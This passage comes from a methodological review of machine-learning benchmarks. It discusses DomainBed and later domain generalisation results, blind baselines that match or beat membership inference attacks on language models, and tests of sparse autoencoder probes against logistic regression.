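Weak comparisons explain part of the earlier gains. Some earlier papers had used a ResNet-18, and replacing it with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead in the top row. This average understates the effect because two of the seven datasets contain digits and were always tested with a different, smaller network. On the other five, the ResNet-50 added about five points.

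Tuning on the test domain can also create a large gain. In the Colored MNIST dataset, the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains. IRM, an algorithm that looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same, beat ERM by 10 points (67.7% against 57.8%) when both were tuned with the oracle method. When both were tuned on images from the training domains, IRM led by half a point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that some earlier papers didn't describe how they chose their settings, so readers can't tell how many used test data.

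Many of the specialised algorithms reduce to ERM when one of their settings is zero, much as ODIN includes MSP as a special case. This helps explain why most of them could match the baseline.

The results have the same weakness as OpenOOD's, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had to implement other people's methods. RSC, one of the 13 algorithms, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS but scored 85.2% in DomainBed, just below ERM's 85.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say their findings don't refute earlier work, because better implementations of some algorithms might still beat ERM.

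### Domain generalisation after DomainBed

DomainBed's protocol has since become the de facto standard, according to *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026). Larger gains over ERM appeared once researchers started from networks with much more pre-training. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) compared ERM with newer methods on five DomainBed datasets, starting each method from a version of CLIP. It also divided the test images by how well CLIP matched each one to its label before further training.

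| Training | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training on the test domain as well | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood beat ERM by 12.6 points, while CORAL still did no better than ERM. Nearly half of CLIPood's lead comes from ERM making CLIP worse, because ordinary fine-tuning overwrote useful features. CLIPood limits this by averaging the new weights with the original ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pre-training instead of learning new features that generalise. Even so, CLIPood was 10 points ahead of ERM on the poorly matched images. The comparison is less controlled than the 2021 one because Teterwak and colleagues used the settings recommended by each method's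 inventors instead of tuning every method equally.

CLIP's success depends on training on many kinds of image. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP models trained on a single domain generalised about as poorly as models trained on ImageNet.

As in OOD detection, a method's lead over the baseline can depend on the network. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tests a method that gives the classifier the domain of each image. On PACS, the method beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) by 1.4 points with a small DINOv2 network and by 0.2 with a large one. With a large CLIP network, both scored 98.6%. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gained between 2.1 and 4.2 points on three datasets when the pre-trained network stayed frozen, but only matched ERM in a test that fine-tuned the whole network. The new domain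 in that test was photographs, and ImageNet pre-training already makes that domain easy.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison for classifiers that combine inputs such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. Their tables show more benefit from those methods than this conclusion suggests. Three of the eight (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten of the main comparisons with several training domains. MOOSA's lead ranged from 1 point on judging sentiment to 8 points on diagnosing motor faults, where it scored 78.2% against ERM's 69.9%. But the rankings changed between tasks. MBCD was best on some of the kitchen videos but came last on motor faults, behind ERM.

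### Blind baselines for membership inference

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. It could expose the use of copyrighted material, or show that benchmark questions had leaked into training. One such attack, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities that a language model assigns to the least probable words or word pieces in a text. A high average suggests that the model trained on the text.

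Testing a membership inference attack requires members, which were in the training data, and non-members, which weren't. Many developers don't release their training data or a matching set of held-out examples, so researchers have often assembled the two groups afterwards from different dates or sources. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight such test sets in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. For each, they built a "blind" baseline, which predicts membership from the example without using the model.

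| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all months against one | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
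| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from 2023 or later. A rule that checks only whether the latest date in the text is before 2023 found 52.3% of the members, which is more than the best attack found. The result in the table comes from a classifier that uses only the words in the text.

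Matching the two groups more carefully didn't solve the problem. The Gutenberg test uses only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the preface that the website adds changed format between the two collections, with links ending in ".htm" in the older files and ".html" in the newer ones. When Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, their baseline found 16.6% of the members, slightly fewer than the best attack. In LAION-MI, a translation program produced the non-members' captions, so stray Russian letters appeared mostly in the members' captions.

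These differences resemble the resizing artefacts in some OOD test sets, which also let a detector succeed without the ability that the test was meant to measure. But most of the blind baselines were trained on labelled members and non-members from the same test set, an advantage that the attacks lacked, and two of their leads over the attacks were below half a point. The results therefore show only that these tests can't determine whether the attacks extract anything from a model.

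Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers split the data at random before training. The Pile, a large text collection with an official test set, is one source of such splits. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), Duan and colleagues used the Pile to test attacks on language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that the attacks did barely better than chance. *CheckMIABench* (2026) confirms that blind classifiers get no signal on a cleaned split of the Pile, and finds that current attacks have limited success there. One attack, MoPe, found members at 2.5 times the chance rate on a model with 70 million parameters, but did worse on larger models.

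The strongest membership inference attacks train extra "reference" models to estimate how a model would treat a text it hadn't trained on. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that these attacks can still succeed on pre-trained language models, but that their overall success is limited.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature, called a latent, stands for a concept people can understand. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether these latents help with probing, which is training a small classifier to detect a property from the activations. One of their 113 tasks was to tell from a headline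 whether the story had made the front page.

The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours, trained directly on activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B. The competing probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. Ten settings were available for every method.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task using validation data, because picking the best of many autoencoder probes on test results would have favoured those probes. They then compared the test AUROC with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered average performance. The probes didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and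 logistic regression did at least as well when some training labels were wrong.

The autoencoder probes also often generalised worse than logistic regression when the prompts changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 99%. Its AUROC fell to 64% on French translations because it responded to the English words more than to the idea.

An earlier study by Bricken and other researchers had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. It used one dataset and took each latent's highest value across the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had so far used only the last token. When they gave the autoencoder probes the whole text, the share of datasets on which these probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that also uses the whole text and learns how much weight to give each part. The earlier study's baseline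 had used the whole text too, but it took the highest value of each raw activation, which Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly.

Kantamneni and colleagues say that they used 60 datasets, but the three percentages in the last comparison match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets. The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% may therefore amount to only five fewer wins.

The autoencoders were still useful for examining data. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, including some that a standard grammar dataset had labelled as correct. On the examples that three language models together classified as mislabelled, this latent was more accurate than logistic regression. But logistic regression also helped reveal the labelling errors, so the autoencoder wasn't essential for finding them.

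Kantamneni and colleagues don't reject sparse autoencoders on the basis of their results, because probing is only a proxy for how well a method explains a model. But they say researchers should put as much effort into the baseline as into the new method. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, agrees that the choice of baseline mattered. It adds that other groups' positive results needn't conflict with those of Kantamneni and colleagues, since the groups used different features, classifiers and ways of combining information across a text. A direct test would change those choices one at a time while keeping the model, data and tuning budget fixed.

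### Differences from the MSP case

Much of the correction in DomainBed and the later autoencoder tests came from improving the baseline. MSP is harder to improve in this way because it uses no extra data and has no settings to tune. A poorly trained classifier can make MSP look weak, as work on open-set recognition showed, and so can rounding errors, but poor tuning of MSP itself can't explain why another method scores higher.

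Giving every method the same tuning budget doesn't make a comparison with MSP fair, because twenty trials can improve both ERM and its rivals but not MSP. Fairness depends more on where the tuning images come from.

Researchers also disagree about what an OOD detector should flag, including whether it should flag changes in appearance such as blur. By contrast, whether a document was in the training data is a factual question, although near-duplicates make the answer less clear. If members and non-members come from a random split, a blind classifier should score 50%, and any higher score points to a fault in the test. OOD detection has no such check, because the familiar and unfamiliar images are supposed to come from different distributions, and a classifier trained on examples of both could often separate them even if the test had no fault. The closest equivalent to a blind baseline is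 probably the test by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky with untrained networks, which can show a response to blur but not whether that response is wrong.

Some elaborate OOD detectors also kept larger gains than the methods in the original DomainBed study. CORAL led ERM by at most 1.8 points of accuracy, whereas ASH led MSP by more than 10 points of AUROC in its best OpenOOD 1.5 result. These measures aren't strictly comparable, but OOD detection looks more like the later work on domain generalisation. In both, some methods have large leads under particular conditions, but those leads often shrink or reverse with another network or task.

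These cases do not show how often a simple baseline matches newer methods. They are known largely because the newer methods did worse than expected, and a re-test that confirms a published gain attracts less attention. Estimating the rate would require a sample of re-evaluations chosen without regard to their results.
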